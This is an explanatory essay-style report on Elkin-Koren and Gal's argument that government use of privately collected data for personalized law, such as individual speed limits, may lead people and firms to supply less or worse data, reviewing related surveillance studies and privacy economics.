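# Elkin-Koren and Gal on how government use of private data may chill data markets

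## What is governance-by-data, and which assumption does the essay challenge?

Governance-by-data is governments' use of large data sets to make and enforce law. Private firms collect much of this data for commercial reasons. A car manufacturer records how people drive in order to improve its cars, and a state that obtains the records can use them to catch speeding drivers. In *The Chilling Effect of Governance-by-Data on Data Markets* (2019), the legal scholars Niva Elkin-Koren and Michal Gal argue that this government use may damage the supply of data it depends on. People who expect the state to read their data may withhold some of it, and firms may then collect less data or worse data. The essay is theoretical and presents no data of its own, and most of its claims are about what may happen.

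Elkin-Koren and Gal were both professors at the University of Haifa's Faculty of Law when the essay appeared. Elkin-Koren directed the university's Center for Cyber Law and Policy, and a 2019 profile by the Berlin cultural centre HKW lists innovation policy, digital governance and online intermediaries among her subjects. Gal directed the Forum for Law and Markets and was president of an international society of competition law scholars. The university's profile of Gal lists work on competition policy, intellectual property and technology. Both backgrounds show in the essay, which treats a familiar worry about state power online as a problem about markets.

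The essay began as a paper for a symposium on personalized law, meaning legal rules tailored to each individual by analysing data about that person. The University of Chicago Law Review (2019) lists Omri Ben-Shahar, Anthony Casey, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz as organizers of the April 2018 symposium. Elkin-Koren's talk there was titled "Governance by Data: Personalized Law and Data Capitalism", according to her Tel Aviv University curriculum vitae. A 2018 working version was titled *The Chilling Effect of Governance-by-data on Innovation*. The published title replaces "Innovation" with "Data Markets", where the chilling effect would begin, though Elkin-Koren and Gal still call the effect on innovation the most important one.

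Elkin-Koren and Gal distinguish three forms of governance-by-data, in which the government uses data to set enforcement priorities, to prove violations, or to determine the content of a rule. With driving records, for example, police could choose which roads to watch, a prosecutor could show that a particular driver broke the speed limit, or lawmakers could base the speed limit itself on the records. Elkin-Koren and Gal focus on the last form and say that many of their arguments also apply to the others. How far they apply probably varies, because a personal speed limit needs a file on each driver, while a patrol plan needs only totals for each road.

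### A speed limit for each driver

A speed limit that applies to everyone on the road could instead be personalized, based on the driver's experience, driving history and current road conditions. In another of the essay's examples, a state could issue disabled parking permits for a temporary health condition or to someone driving young children. Cars, roads and parking facilities could apply such rules in real time by opening a parking space, issuing a ticket or, after a warning, disabling a car remotely.

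In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, the symposium's general essay, Casey and Niblett describe the extreme version, the "microdirective". Lawmakers state only a goal, and an algorithm uses data to turn it into a specific command, delivered when the citizen needs it, for instance on the dashboard. A smart traffic light is an early example. It uses data on traffic and other conditions, more than any driver could process, to choose between red and green. Stating the goal is harder than it sounds, because an algorithm told only to minimize accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Someone has to decide in advance how much added risk to accept for a faster journey.

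The main argument for taking this trouble is efficiency. Courts measure a defendant's care against the "reasonable person", an imaginary citizen of ordinary prudence. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) would replace this figure with the "reasonable you". Their example is a 65-year-old driver travelling at 35 miles per hour when a child runs into the street. Under existing law, a court asks whether that speed was reasonable for an average driver. With a personalized standard, it would consider whether the speed was reasonable for this driver, given what it can learn about the driver's record, reactions and habits.

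The economic argument for the proposal uses the Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. Under this test, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would avert. P differs from driver to driver. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down on a wet road costs any driver $5 in time, and that it prevents $2 of expected harm when the driver has sharp eyesight and $8 when the driver has poor eyesight. A rule that slows both drivers costs $10 and prevents $10 of harm, so it produces no net benefit, and neither does a rule that slows neither driver. A rule that slows only the driver with poor eyesight costs $5 and prevents $8 of harm, a net gain of $3 that uniform law forgoes for each such pair of drivers.

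Ben-Shahar and Porat also distinguish riskiness from skill. Poor eyesight makes a driver more dangerous at any given speed, which is a reason to demand more care. Skill is how well a person can use a precaution. If a costly safety device works only when experts use it, it may make sense to require it only of experts. Ben-Shahar and Porat find personalization by risk easier to defend in an important set of cases, and an individual speed limit is largely personalization of that kind.

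Lawyers have long known that a uniform standard fits many people badly, but they lacked the information to tailor it. In 1837 an English court refused to take into account the limited abilities of a man who had caused a fire, because a standard based on them would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes later defended the uniform standard because a person's powers and limitations could not be measured precisely. Courts have since made exceptions where the difference is easy to see, as with children and people with physical disabilities. Big data appears to make differences among everybody else measurable too. Porat makes this point in the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), saying that law "had to wait for the data revolution to emerge". The proposal to tailor law to individuals therefore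 depends on a continuing supply of data far more than ordinary legislation does.

In the same article, Ben-Shahar illustrates how many lives data-driven rules could save. If 40,000 people die on American roads each year, cutting that number by 30 percent would save 12,000 lives. The 30 percent is an assumption, not a trial result, but the example shows that the argument for these rules rests on their consequences. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, disputes the claim that personalization can serve any goal a lawmaker likes. He argues that its best justification is welfarist or utilitarian, meaning that it makes people better off in total. Elkin-Koren and Gal also base their objection on welfare, asking whether personalized law would increase it once people and firms have adjusted.

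### Who holds the data

A speed camera needs little more than a car's speed and number plate. Elkin-Koren and Gal list what a personalized speed limit might require: the circumstances, such as the weather or an emergency; general traits of the driver, such as youth, inexperience or repeated offences; and the driver's actual abilities and patterns, including eyesight, reactions to changing conditions and any tendency to drive recklessly. The state would need more data than it uses now, and the data would have to be more varied, current and accurate. It would often have to combine data from several sources.

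Some forms of personalization need only data that governments already have. Finland, for example, sets traffic fines by the offender's disposable income, which appears on tax returns. The essay's other examples of state data are censuses and speed cameras. None of these sources shows how a person brakes in the rain, but the sensors that manufacturers operate in cars do. Phone applications log where people go, and wearable devices log their health. The essay calls the person or organization that the data describe, such as the driver, a data subject. It calls the firm that gathers the data, such as the manufacturer or application company, a data collector. A government could try to collect the same data itself, but it might pay to repeat work that firms have already done. It could not get some data at all, because they arise only in dealings between a firm and its customer.

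Casey and Niblett expect driving to be among the first areas of personalized law because data on driving are plentiful. They conclude that the supply of data will strongly influence where such law emerges. They treat that supply as given in each field, whereas Elkin-Koren and Gal ask what happens to it once such law is in place.

### The second use that looks free

Elkin-Koren and Gal describe data markets as a chain with three links. The first is collection, in which a firm records information and organizes it so that a computer can search it for patterns. The second is synthesis and analysis, in which the firm combines different kinds of data and looks for correlations. The third is use, in which the results inform predictions, decisions and new products. Use also produces new data, and data about past predictions make later ones better. For example, a manufacturer might learn from its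 records that a braking system responds poorly to a certain style of driving, change the system, and then learn from the next round of records whether the change worked.

In the essay, data sharing means that private firms pass data to the government for use in governing. Data are nonrivalrous, which means that one party can use them without reducing what is left for others. After the police read a driving record, for example, the car's manufacturer can still use it. Digital copies also cost very little to pass on. Sharing therefore seems to provide a second benefit from data the firm has already paid for. If the manufacturer loses nothing and the roads become safer, refusing to share looks wasteful.

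Elkin-Koren and Gal accept that data are nonrivalrous, but they object that this property describes data that already exist, while the policy will operate for years and depend on data not yet collected. They redraw the chain so that it splits after analysis into private use and government use, both of which affect later collection. Private use mostly encourages gathering more data, while government use may give a reason to gather less or to supply misleading data.

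Elkin-Koren and Gal challenge the assumption that government use of private data does not affect firms' incentive to collect it. They argue that earlier scholars largely took this incentive as given, and supposed that firms would keep collecting data as before and at most put up higher barriers against the government. This habit continued after the essay was published. In *What Is Personalized Law?*, Ben-Shahar (2022) mentions in parentheses the question of where the data will come from, as an example of a technological question that is not among the biggest. For Ben-Shahar, the biggest questions concern justice, discrimination and social coordination.

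Governance-by-data may make some data less worthwhile for firms to collect or share. More fundamentally, in the authors' view, data subjects may become less willing to let firms collect data at all, because a record that once led to an advertisement could now lead to a stricter legal duty. The essay's title calls this a chilling effect, meaning that people or firms hold back from lawful conduct, such as buying a car that records their driving, because they fear the consequences. The authors claim only that "in some instances" the incentive to collect data falls as more data is shared for governance. They allow that many people may not change their behaviour and that some may share more.

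### The older question about privacy

Elkin-Koren had spent years studying a different problem raised by the same facts. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren (2003), in *The Invisible Handshake*, traced how the state recruits private parties to carry out government tasks on the internet. Elkin-Koren and Haber (2016), in *Governance by Proxy*, examined the legal framework through which agencies obtain information from intermediaries, and its implications for civil liberties. Such work concerns whether the state should see the data, and under what safeguards. It need not consider how the data came to exist, because a search may be wrongful even if no one behaves differently afterwards.

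The question in the 2019 essay would remain even if every safeguard worked and every citizen had consented to the law. It also affects the estimate of the law's benefits. Ben-Shahar concedes, in the law school's article, that so much personal data in government hands might "raise a greater chill in our bones" than the same data in the hands of Facebook or Google, and then asks what privacy is worth against 12,000 lives. That comparison treats the number of lives saved as fixed. If drivers respond to the discomfort by avoiding cars that record them, the algorithm has less data to learn from and may save fewer lives.

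Casey and Niblett describe another way personalized law could spoil its own data, even if nobody is reluctant to share it. Researchers could tell when judges had wrongly denied bail only because more lenient judges had released similar defendants. An algorithm that decided every case alike would erase that variation, and with it the means of discovering the algorithm's mistakes. Casey and Niblett suggest adding some artificial randomness. The system's designer can do that, but cannot collect data from a driver who has bought a car without sensors.

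### What the essay leaves out

Elkin-Koren and Gal do not address whether personalized law is desirable, although they note concerns about privacy, equality and civil liberties, and say it could improve enforcement, make rules fit better and reduce institutionalized discrimination. Nor do they determine the optimal amount of data. They observe that firms can collect too much if they fail to turn the data into better products or decisions. Because the optimal amount is left open, a fall in collection is not necessarily a loss, and the essay can at most indicate the direction in which data markets may move.

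Elkin-Koren and Gal also leave governance by private firms for later work, though they note that some of their arguments apply to it. Their example is the insurer John Hancock, which offers cheaper life insurance to customers who wear a health monitor and hopes to change how they live. Verstein, writing for the same symposium, contends that private lawmakers are often the best placed to personalize law and that the state's role should shrink. If that is right, much personalized law would fall outside the case Elkin-Koren and Gal analyse, in which a firm collects the data and a government uses it.

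## Why would people withhold from the state data that they give to companies?

John Hancock's customers let the insurer track their health in return for a lower premium, which poses a difficulty for Elkin-Koren and Gal's argument. Many people say they value privacy highly yet disclose personal data for small rewards, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. If a discount overcomes their worries about a company, they may not mind much if the government reads the same data too. Many devices also record continuously, so personalized law might seem to add only one more use for data that firms already have.

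Elkin-Koren and Gal accept the paradox but note that researchers disagree about its cause. Some think people do not know the risks or the alternatives. Others think people prefer an immediate benefit to avoiding an abstract future harm. Sprigman and Tontrup (2024), in *Privacy Decision-Making and the Effects of Privacy Choice Architecture*, used three experiments to argue that a cognitive error explains why privacy notices fail to help people choose well. The cause matters for personalized law because a driver who shares data only because the harm seems remote may stop once the dashboard shows a lower speed limit than other drivers get, while a driver who does not mind sharing will continue. The paradox therefore leaves open how people would treat the state, but it is a reason not to predict their behaviour from what they say about privacy.

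### What a legal duty adds

Elkin-Koren and Gal reply that government use of data affects people as citizens as well as consumers. A company can charge a reckless driver more, but a state can punish the driver for exceeding a speed limit set for that driver individually. Citing the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, Elkin-Koren and Gal say that even sceptics about chilling effects expect them when surveillance makes bad consequences more likely.

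The most obvious consequence of sharing data with the state is a stricter legal duty. If a product's records show that its user tends to be negligent, the law may demand more care from that user, who then has a reason to withhold the records. Elkin-Koren and Gal argue that paying people for their data would not solve this problem. In an invented example, a lower speed limit would cost a reckless driver $300 a year in lost time and fines, so the driver would share the data only for $300 or more. But a payment that large would offset the whole burden of the stricter rule and so remove its deterrent effect.

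A government could also use the data for purposes far from the original one. Google and Amazon record what people read online to predict what those people will want next. A government could use the same records to measure how well students read and how well their teachers perform, and then make decisions about a child's future or a teacher's promotion.

People who have done nothing wrong may still fear mistakes. An algorithm that works from partial data can impose a duty on the wrong person, and the mistake may take a long time to correct. A driver who has become more careful may not know when the data will reflect it, much as a borrower may wait a long time for a better credit rating. Until then, the driver has a reason to avoid having some trips recorded. Elkin-Koren and Gal also doubt that the state is always benevolent. An agency could give extra weight to features of the data that suit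 a political goal, and Elkin-Koren and Gal expect this manipulation to become easier as the analysis becomes more complex.

Other people may also notice a personal rule. If a driver is limited to 30 miles per hour where others may go 50, firms could infer that the driver is reckless and change their offers without paying to analyse the driver themselves. Data that one company passed to the government would then affect how the driver is treated by companies that never held the data.

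### Why a careful driver might hold back

Most of these reasons are strongest for bad drivers. A careful driver could gain a higher speed limit by sharing data. Elkin-Koren and Gal argue that uncertainty may deter careful drivers too, because the benefit depends on current laws and correlations, which may change while the data stays on record. For example, lawmakers might forbid risk scores that use gender, or analysts might find that people whose social media posts seem disorganized drive more dangerously.

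As an example of the second possibility, Elkin-Koren and Gal cite firstcarquote, an application designed to price insurance for young drivers from their Facebook posts. Short, concrete sentences and lists counted as signs of a conscientious driver and earned a discount. Frequent exclamation marks and words such as "always" or "never" suggested overconfidence and raised the price. Few people writing a post would guess that their punctuation might affect the price of their car insurance.

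Suppose a higher speed limit saves a careful driver time worth $50 a year, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that a new analysis of the same data will cost the driver $600. The expected loss is $60 a year, so the driver does better by withholding the data. These figures are invented, and a real driver could not do this calculation, because nobody knows the odds, the cost or which area of law the data might affect next. But a driver who thinks new correlations are as likely to help as to harm has little reason to withhold the data, unless they dislike risk.

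A driver's score could change even if the law and the driver stayed the same. In *Unstable Personalized Law*, a response to a book on the subject, Gillis (2024) examines models that predict whether borrowers will repay. Small changes to the training set, the past cases a model learns from, can give the same borrower a different risk score while the model's overall accuracy stays stable, because accuracy is an average. For example, two versions of a model might each misjudge 10 out of 100 drivers, with no driver misjudged by both. Replacing one version with the other would then change the classification of 20 drivers but leave the error rate the same. Legal rules based on the scores would change too. This instability gives careful drivers a sound reason to worry, though they may not know about it or act on it.

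### Harms that carry no penalty

People are more willing to share data when they feel they control the decision, even if that control is an illusion. A customer can usually change suppliers or do without a product, with some difficulty, but changing governments or opting out of their laws is much harder. Elkin-Koren and Gal concede that this contrast is already fading, because sensors now record people regardless of what they choose. The US Supreme Court still distinguishes between companies and the state. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that phone users do not voluntarily take the risk of turning over a full record of their movements.

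Personalized law may also pressure people to behave the same way in every part of their lives. Elkin-Koren and Gal imagine someone who is prudent in most things but reckless in one area where only they can be hurt. An algorithm that treats data from every area alike might give this person a high risk score, and the person could respond by giving up the risky activity or hiding it. A strict personalized rule might also make people feel inferior and lower their social status, especially when it reflects a trait they cannot control, such as poor eyesight. These harms are plausible, but Elkin-Koren and Gal offer less evidence that such feelings would lead people to withhold data.

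### Searches and page views after Snowden

When they wrote, Elkin-Koren and Gal knew of no research on how personalized law would affect people's conduct. They used the reaction to Edward Snowden's disclosures as one of several "rough indicators". In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The episode is a useful but imperfect comparison because users learned that data they had given to companies might also reach the state.

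Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches before and after the disclosures. They took 282 search terms from a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to cause trouble with the US government, a friend or others. Marthews and Tucker then followed weekly searches during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. In simplified form, their model is:

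V = β × S × A + term effect + country effect + week effect

V is search volume on Google's scale from 0 to 100. S is 1 for terms rated above average for trouble and 0 for the rest. A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The last three items allow for the usual popularity of each term, differences between countries and events that affect all searches in a given week. β then measures how much more the sensitive searches changed than the others did.

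For searches likely to cause trouble with the government, β was about −2.1, against an average search volume of 13. Marthews and Tucker describe the fall as roughly 10 percent. In the United States alone, β for these searches was −3.3, while searches likely to cause trouble with a friend did not fall significantly, which supports the idea that the state has an effect of its own. In the other ten countries, however, searches that might cause trouble with a friend also fell.

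Marthews and Tucker found no similar change at the same point in 2012, so the season probably does not explain the result. Google's data are relative, so they cannot show how many searches people gave up. When two people on Twitter repeated a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, the statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the claim "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

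The second study, Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined what people read. It tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Views fell by more than 30 percent immediately after the disclosures.

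That figure overstates the likely effect of surveillance, partly because conflicts in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 drew many readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, views fell immediately by just under 25 percent. They then declined from month to month, whereas they had been rising before the disclosures. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent at the same time, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain. Articles on domestic security agencies and infrastructure, which were less likely to worry readers, showed no comparable change.

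Penney had no true control group, because online surveillance could affect everyone. The data also do not show where readers lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The chilling effect may also have limits. The Hamas article received 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, and one of Penney's explanations is that interest in the war outweighed concern about surveillance. Similarly, people who need a car may accept one that records them.

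### Experiments on being watched

Elkin-Koren and Gal also cite *Sharing is daring* (Hermstrüwer and Dickert 2017), an experiment on how people behave when others may see their choices. Participants played dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money with another, and could consent, for a reward, to the publication of personal information on a Google website. Offering this choice prominently was enough to make people follow social norms more closely, and a right to have the information deleted did not seem to reduce the effect. An earlier version, *Tearing the Veil of Privacy Law* (2013), describes the reward as a price that people accept for complying more closely with social norms.

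The experiment supports the concern about pressure to conform, but it does not show that people withhold data from the state. The only immediate risk was publicity, and the consent options could entice participants to give up their privacy. People may therefore hand over their data but also change their behaviour, which would make the data less representative of how they normally act.

A newer experiment by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), tests more directly whether awareness of surveillance makes people hold back. Over six weeks in 2023, the researchers sent 19 prompts to each of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They randomly chose whether each prompt would include a description of "dataveillance", the automated and continuous collection and analysis of digital traces. Participants then reported how comfortable they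 felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online.

In an experiment by Festic and colleagues, participants felt less comfortable when their exposure was higher than usual for them, but those with more exposure overall were not reliably less comfortable than those with less. This fits temporary unease better than lasting withdrawal. The experiment measured reported comfort, and the privacy paradox is a reason not to assume that people also change their behavior. Because Festic and colleagues treat surveillance by companies and by states together, their experiment cannot show how much worse people feel when the state is involved.

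### Secret access and announced access

The NSA's access was secret, which is another weakness of the Snowden studies as evidence about personalized law. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that each social context has its own norms about who may collect information, who may receive it and under what circumstances. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. People who cut back their searches in 2013 may have been reacting to a breach of such norms rather than to government use as such. Companies can provoke a similar reaction without government involvement. In 2017, users abandoned the AccuWeather app after learning that it sent location data to another firm.

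Elkin-Koren and Gal raise the objection that personalized law would not involve the same breach if the government announced in advance what data it would use. They answer that people who know about the access are still likely to change their behaviour, because the data can now affect their legal rights and duties. This inference is reasonable, but the Snowden studies cannot confirm it, because the disclosures revealed secret access and a possible threat from the state at the same time.

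Festic and colleagues summarize two studies of public laws that come closer to the situation Elkin-Koren and Gal have in mind. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than 7 million Facebook comments from before and after a German law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but they found no other sign of self-censorship. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong in two waves, before and after a national security law. They found no direct chilling effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear led them to manage their privacy more strictly and become more politically engaged. People may thus guard their data without giving up the activity that produces it. However, both studies concern political speech, and a driver deciding whether to buy a car with sensors faces a different choice.

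An individual speed limit would also be more personal than the surveillance Snowden revealed. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker contrast mass surveillance with a police car at the roadside. They accept that open surveillance of one person is a stronger sign of government interest in that person than mass collection. A limit on the dashboard, like the police car, is open and directed at one person, so it might have a larger effect than the Snowden disclosures did. But drivers could respond by slowing down, as the law intends, rather than by avoiding the sensors, and then no data would be lost.

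None of these studies tests whether telling people that the government will have access to their data changes their willingness to give it to a company. An experiment could offer drivers the same sensor and discount, tell half of them that the records would also determine their speed limit, and count how many in each group accept.

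## How could government use change the price, quantity and quality of data?

Even if every driver accepted the sensor, the government would have to obtain the records from manufacturers. Elkin-Koren and Gal think the price of this data could be much higher than writers on personalized law tend to assume. They say these writers expect competition to keep it low.

### Why data that are cheap to copy can be expensive to buy

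A manufacturer has to install sensors and then store and organize the readings before there is any data to copy. If all its competitors bear similar costs, the market price of the data must cover those costs in the long run. The government may also need data that firms have no reason of their own to collect. A firm that takes one reading a day to save money might have to take many more to support a speed limit that changes with the weather. Records from different manufacturers would also need a common format so that the same legal principles applied to every driver, and writing and enforcing such a standard is costly.

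Some firms hold data that nobody else can gather. Doctors have patient records, and a company that photographed a town from the air before a flood has maps that no competitor can now make. The more specific a personal rule is, the fewer firms are likely to have the data it requires. A firm without competitors can charge well above its costs, and its price may include part of the law's benefit to the public.

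Buying from several such firms can be harder still. Lawyers and economists call a resource an anticommons when several owners can each block its use. In an invented example, a personal speed limit is worth $90 per driver to the public and requires braking records, eyesight data and phone locations from three different firms. If each firm asks $40, the total is $120 and the government buys nothing, even if each firm would have profited from selling at $25. A firm may also want compensation for lost business or for damage to its reputation for protecting users' privacy.

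A government can do without data it finds too expensive, unless it already depends on the supplier. For example, once some citizens have personal speed limits, the government may have to extend them to others. Switching suppliers could require vetting a new firm, building new interfaces and adapting existing systems to different data, so the current supplier can raise its price.

Elkin-Koren and Gal do not estimate any of these prices. They note that a high price may partly correct itself, because government payments give firms a reason to collect more data and may attract new sellers.

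### Less data

People who fear a stricter legal duty may avoid devices and activities that produce records, if they know that the data is collected and shared. Firms that expect this reaction can promise not to share the data. After the Snowden disclosures, Microsoft and Apple marketed their products as secure from government interception. Apple introduced encryption for which it held no keys, so that it could not hand over the data. In 2016 it publicly challenged an FBI request for access to an iPhone in a national security investigation.

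Firms still resist some government requests for data. *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas* (Trujillo, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, describes a few cases in which large social media companies opposed attempts by US immigration authorities to identify anonymous users. But resisting a subpoena does not reduce the data a firm collects, and encryption may not either, since a phone may record as much as before. These cases are better evidence that firms will limit sharing than that they will collect less.

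Customers may not trust a firm's promise not to share their data, because the firm could change its terms without their noticing or stop caring about its reputation when it leaves the industry. The promise matters even less if the law requires sharing. Customers who object can then protect themselves only by choosing devices that record less, and manufacturers will supply such devices if losing those customers would cost them more than losing the data. Compulsory sharing could therefore stop firms from collecting data that they would otherwise have collected but not shared.

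Data can also move abroad. After the Snowden disclosures, some firms stopped sending data through US cables and invested in cables of their own. Elkin-Koren and Gal argue that foreign firms gained an advantage in some services, which reduced US competitors' ability to collect data. In such cases, the data may still exist but be out of reach of the government that wanted them.

A firm may have another reason to collect less data if government use helps its competitors. For example, a visible speed limit would show them which drivers are risky. Elkin-Koren and Gal also describe a "transparency paradox", in which the openness needed to check that officials have not manipulated an algorithm could expose the firm's data to the market. The firm would then lose its competitive advantage, even though it still had the data.

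*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) suggests how much that advantage can matter in car insurance. It examined a large US insurer that offered discounts to customers who let it monitor their driving. Using a model, Jin and Vasserman predicted that if the insurer had to make the monitoring data public, it would have less reason to pay for the data, fewer drivers would join the program, and consumers would be worse off. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), explains that monitored drivers would pay lower premiums, but the losses from reduced investment in monitoring would be larger. The prediction concerns competing insurers, so it applies to government use only to the extent that such use reveals the data to competitors.

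### Worse data

People who cannot avoid being recorded may try to make the record useless. Elkin-Koren and Gal mention TrackMeNot, a tool that issues random search queries to hide the real ones, and another that clicks on every advertisement. Under personalized law, a reckless driver might swap records with a careful one, with or without that person's consent.

People can also change their behaviour to get a better score. If an algorithm treats tidy social media posts as a sign of careful driving, reckless drivers can learn to write tidy posts, which makes the posts less predictive. Analysts would have to keep updating the algorithm at additional cost. As a warning, Elkin-Koren and Gal cite Google Flu Trends, which miscalculated flu cases because its algorithm was out of date. They also note that this gaming may become harder as a system draws on more accurate and up-to-date data, and on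 more of it.

The records may be misleading even if every one of them is accurate, because the people who withdraw may differ from those who remain. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Of 1,000 drivers, 800 have a 2 percent chance of crashing in a year and 200 have a 10 percent chance. The first group can expect 16 crashes and the second 20, which makes 36 crashes and an average risk of 3.6 percent. Now 100 of the risky drivers switch to cars that record nothing:

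| Drivers in the data | Safe | Risky | Expected crashes | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | 200 | 36 | 3.6% |
| After 100 risky drivers leave | 800 | 100 | 26 | about 2.9% |
| If 100 typical drivers leave instead | 720 | 180 | 32.4 | 3.6% |

The data set shrinks by only 10 percent but loses half its risky cases, so the roads look safer although nobody drives differently. The bias comes from which drivers leave. When the same number of typical drivers leave instead, as in the last row, the average does not change.

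In this example, the government could treat a car without sensors as a warning sign because only risky drivers left. But if 100 safe drivers also left because they dislike being watched, the average risk among the 200 unrecorded drivers would be 6 percent. A rule set at that level would be too strict for the safe drivers and too lenient for the risky ones. Elkin-Koren and Gal likewise argue that nonuse of a device doesn't identify likely offenders, because people have too many different reasons for not using one.

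How much the loss matters also depends on which drivers remain. The 100 risky drivers still in the data may be enough to teach an algorithm how poor eyesight affects braking, but not if, for instance, everyone who drives mainly at night has left.

Jin and Vasserman found evidence of selection in their study of an auto insurer's monitoring program. According to NBER, the drivers who joined were safer than others even after monitoring ended. The researchers also estimated that customers would implicitly pay $93 on average to avoid monitoring, because of either privacy concerns or the effort of driving more carefully. Driving data can therefore underrepresent risky drivers even when only an insurer is monitoring them. Government use might increase this underrepresentation, but the study cannot show by how much.

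However, having less data does not always reduce its quality. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that predicts whether visitors to travel websites will buy something. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, let people refuse to be tracked. The researchers compared websites in countries covered by the GDPR with websites elsewhere and found that the number of cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser, fell by about 12.5 percent. But the company could track the remaining visitors for longer, and its predictions did not become significantly less accurate.

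Aridor and colleagues think the main reason is that people who had been blocking or deleting cookies now opted out instead. Someone who deletes cookies looks like a new visitor each time, which adds false identities to the data, whereas someone who opts out no longer appears in the data. The study concerns commercial tracking, and people may respond differently to the state. Still, it suggests that a government that gave people no way to refuse might get more records but also more false ones.

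### Fewer learning devices and less innovation

Companies can improve some products by using data from the people who use them. Suppose a driver would normally choose a car with sensors because the manufacturer uses records from all its customers to improve the brakes. If the manufacturer shares those records with the government, the driver might buy a car with worse brakes to avoid a lower speed limit. Elkin-Koren and Gal point out that this driver would ignore how their records could have helped the manufacturer protect others, and would probably give too little weight to future improvements in their own car.

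If enough customers made this choice, manufacturers would have less reason to develop learning products. Elkin-Koren and Gal doubt that a manufacturer would stop collecting data entirely, because the data make its cars better than others. But it might collect fewer kinds of data, even if safety then improved more slowly.

Innovation could suffer too, because machine learning finds patterns only in the data it receives. Elkin-Koren and Gal say large data sets have helped reduce traffic congestion and improve the detection of skin cancer. To show how gaps in data can do harm, they cite Joy Buolamwini's finding that facial recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with white men. Researchers attributed this to training data that included too few darker-skinned women. Fear of the state did not cause that gap, so the example shows only that gaps can do harm, whatever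 their cause.

The claim that missing records lead to lost inventions is the least certain part of the argument. Elkin-Koren and Gal say that a small change in the data can sometimes have a large effect, but they accept that more data improve an analysis only up to a point. A manufacturer with records from millions of cars might lose the records of many typical drivers with little effect on its analysis, but it could miss a rare fault if the few drivers who had experienced it stopped sharing their data.

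Government involvement can also increase innovation. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial recognition firms with police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to a lot of surveillance video later developed substantially more commercial software than firms whose contracts provided little. The data flowed from the state to the firm, whereas Elkin-Koren and Gal consider the reverse, so both effects could be real. In a 2021 version of the study, they warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may also distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses.

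### Reasons the supply might hold up

Elkin-Koren and Gal identify several reasons people and firms might keep supplying data. Some people would share more in the hope of getting a better personal rule, and some firms profit from selling data to the state. The data broker ChoicePoint, for example, let police download files on almost any adult. Sharing data with the government could also help firms politically. The writer Jaron Lanier and the scholars Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argue that firms should pay people for their data. A firm could reply that its users already receive a kind of payment if the government uses the data to make everyone better off.

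Many people also have little choice about sharing their data. An insurer may require data before it offers a policy, or may charge much more without it. The essay's extreme example is China's social credit system, which it describes as voluntary but very costly to avoid. Someone with a score could rent a bicycle for 15 cents, while someone without one had to leave a $30 deposit. These details come from a 2017 magazine report and describe the system when Elkin-Koren and Gal wrote, not as it works today.

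Such pressure protects the quantity of data better than the quality, because it affects some people more than others. The deposit matters most to people who do not have $30. A study of data sharing by Facebook users, *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), found that people who put a low value on their data tend to be younger, poorer and less educated. Presenting the choice in a way meant to collect as much data as possible can make this selection bias worse, though the bias can shrink again once a large share of people take part.

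### Do people already share too much?

The essay treats a loss of data mainly as a harm. Some economists argue that people already share too much, because each person's data also reveal something about others. If so, a chilling effect could be beneficial.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that buys data from its users. The platform gains 1 for each unit of information it learns about a user, and the user loses v, the value of that much privacy. A sale therefore creates value overall only if v is less than 1. In their simplest example there are two users with the same v, and ρ measures how closely their characteristics are correlated. When both sell, the price each receives is:

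p = v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))

If the users have nothing in common, ρ is 0 and the price is 0.5v. If ρ is 0.9, the price falls to about 0.22v. The platform can already learn a lot about each user from the other's data, so refusing to sell protects little privacy.

Now suppose that v is 2, so users value their privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. The platform can still buy the data for about 0.44 per user. It gains about 0.63 from what it learns about each user, and each user loses privacy worth about 1.25. The platform profits from the sale even though the users' loss of privacy is greater than the value of the information.

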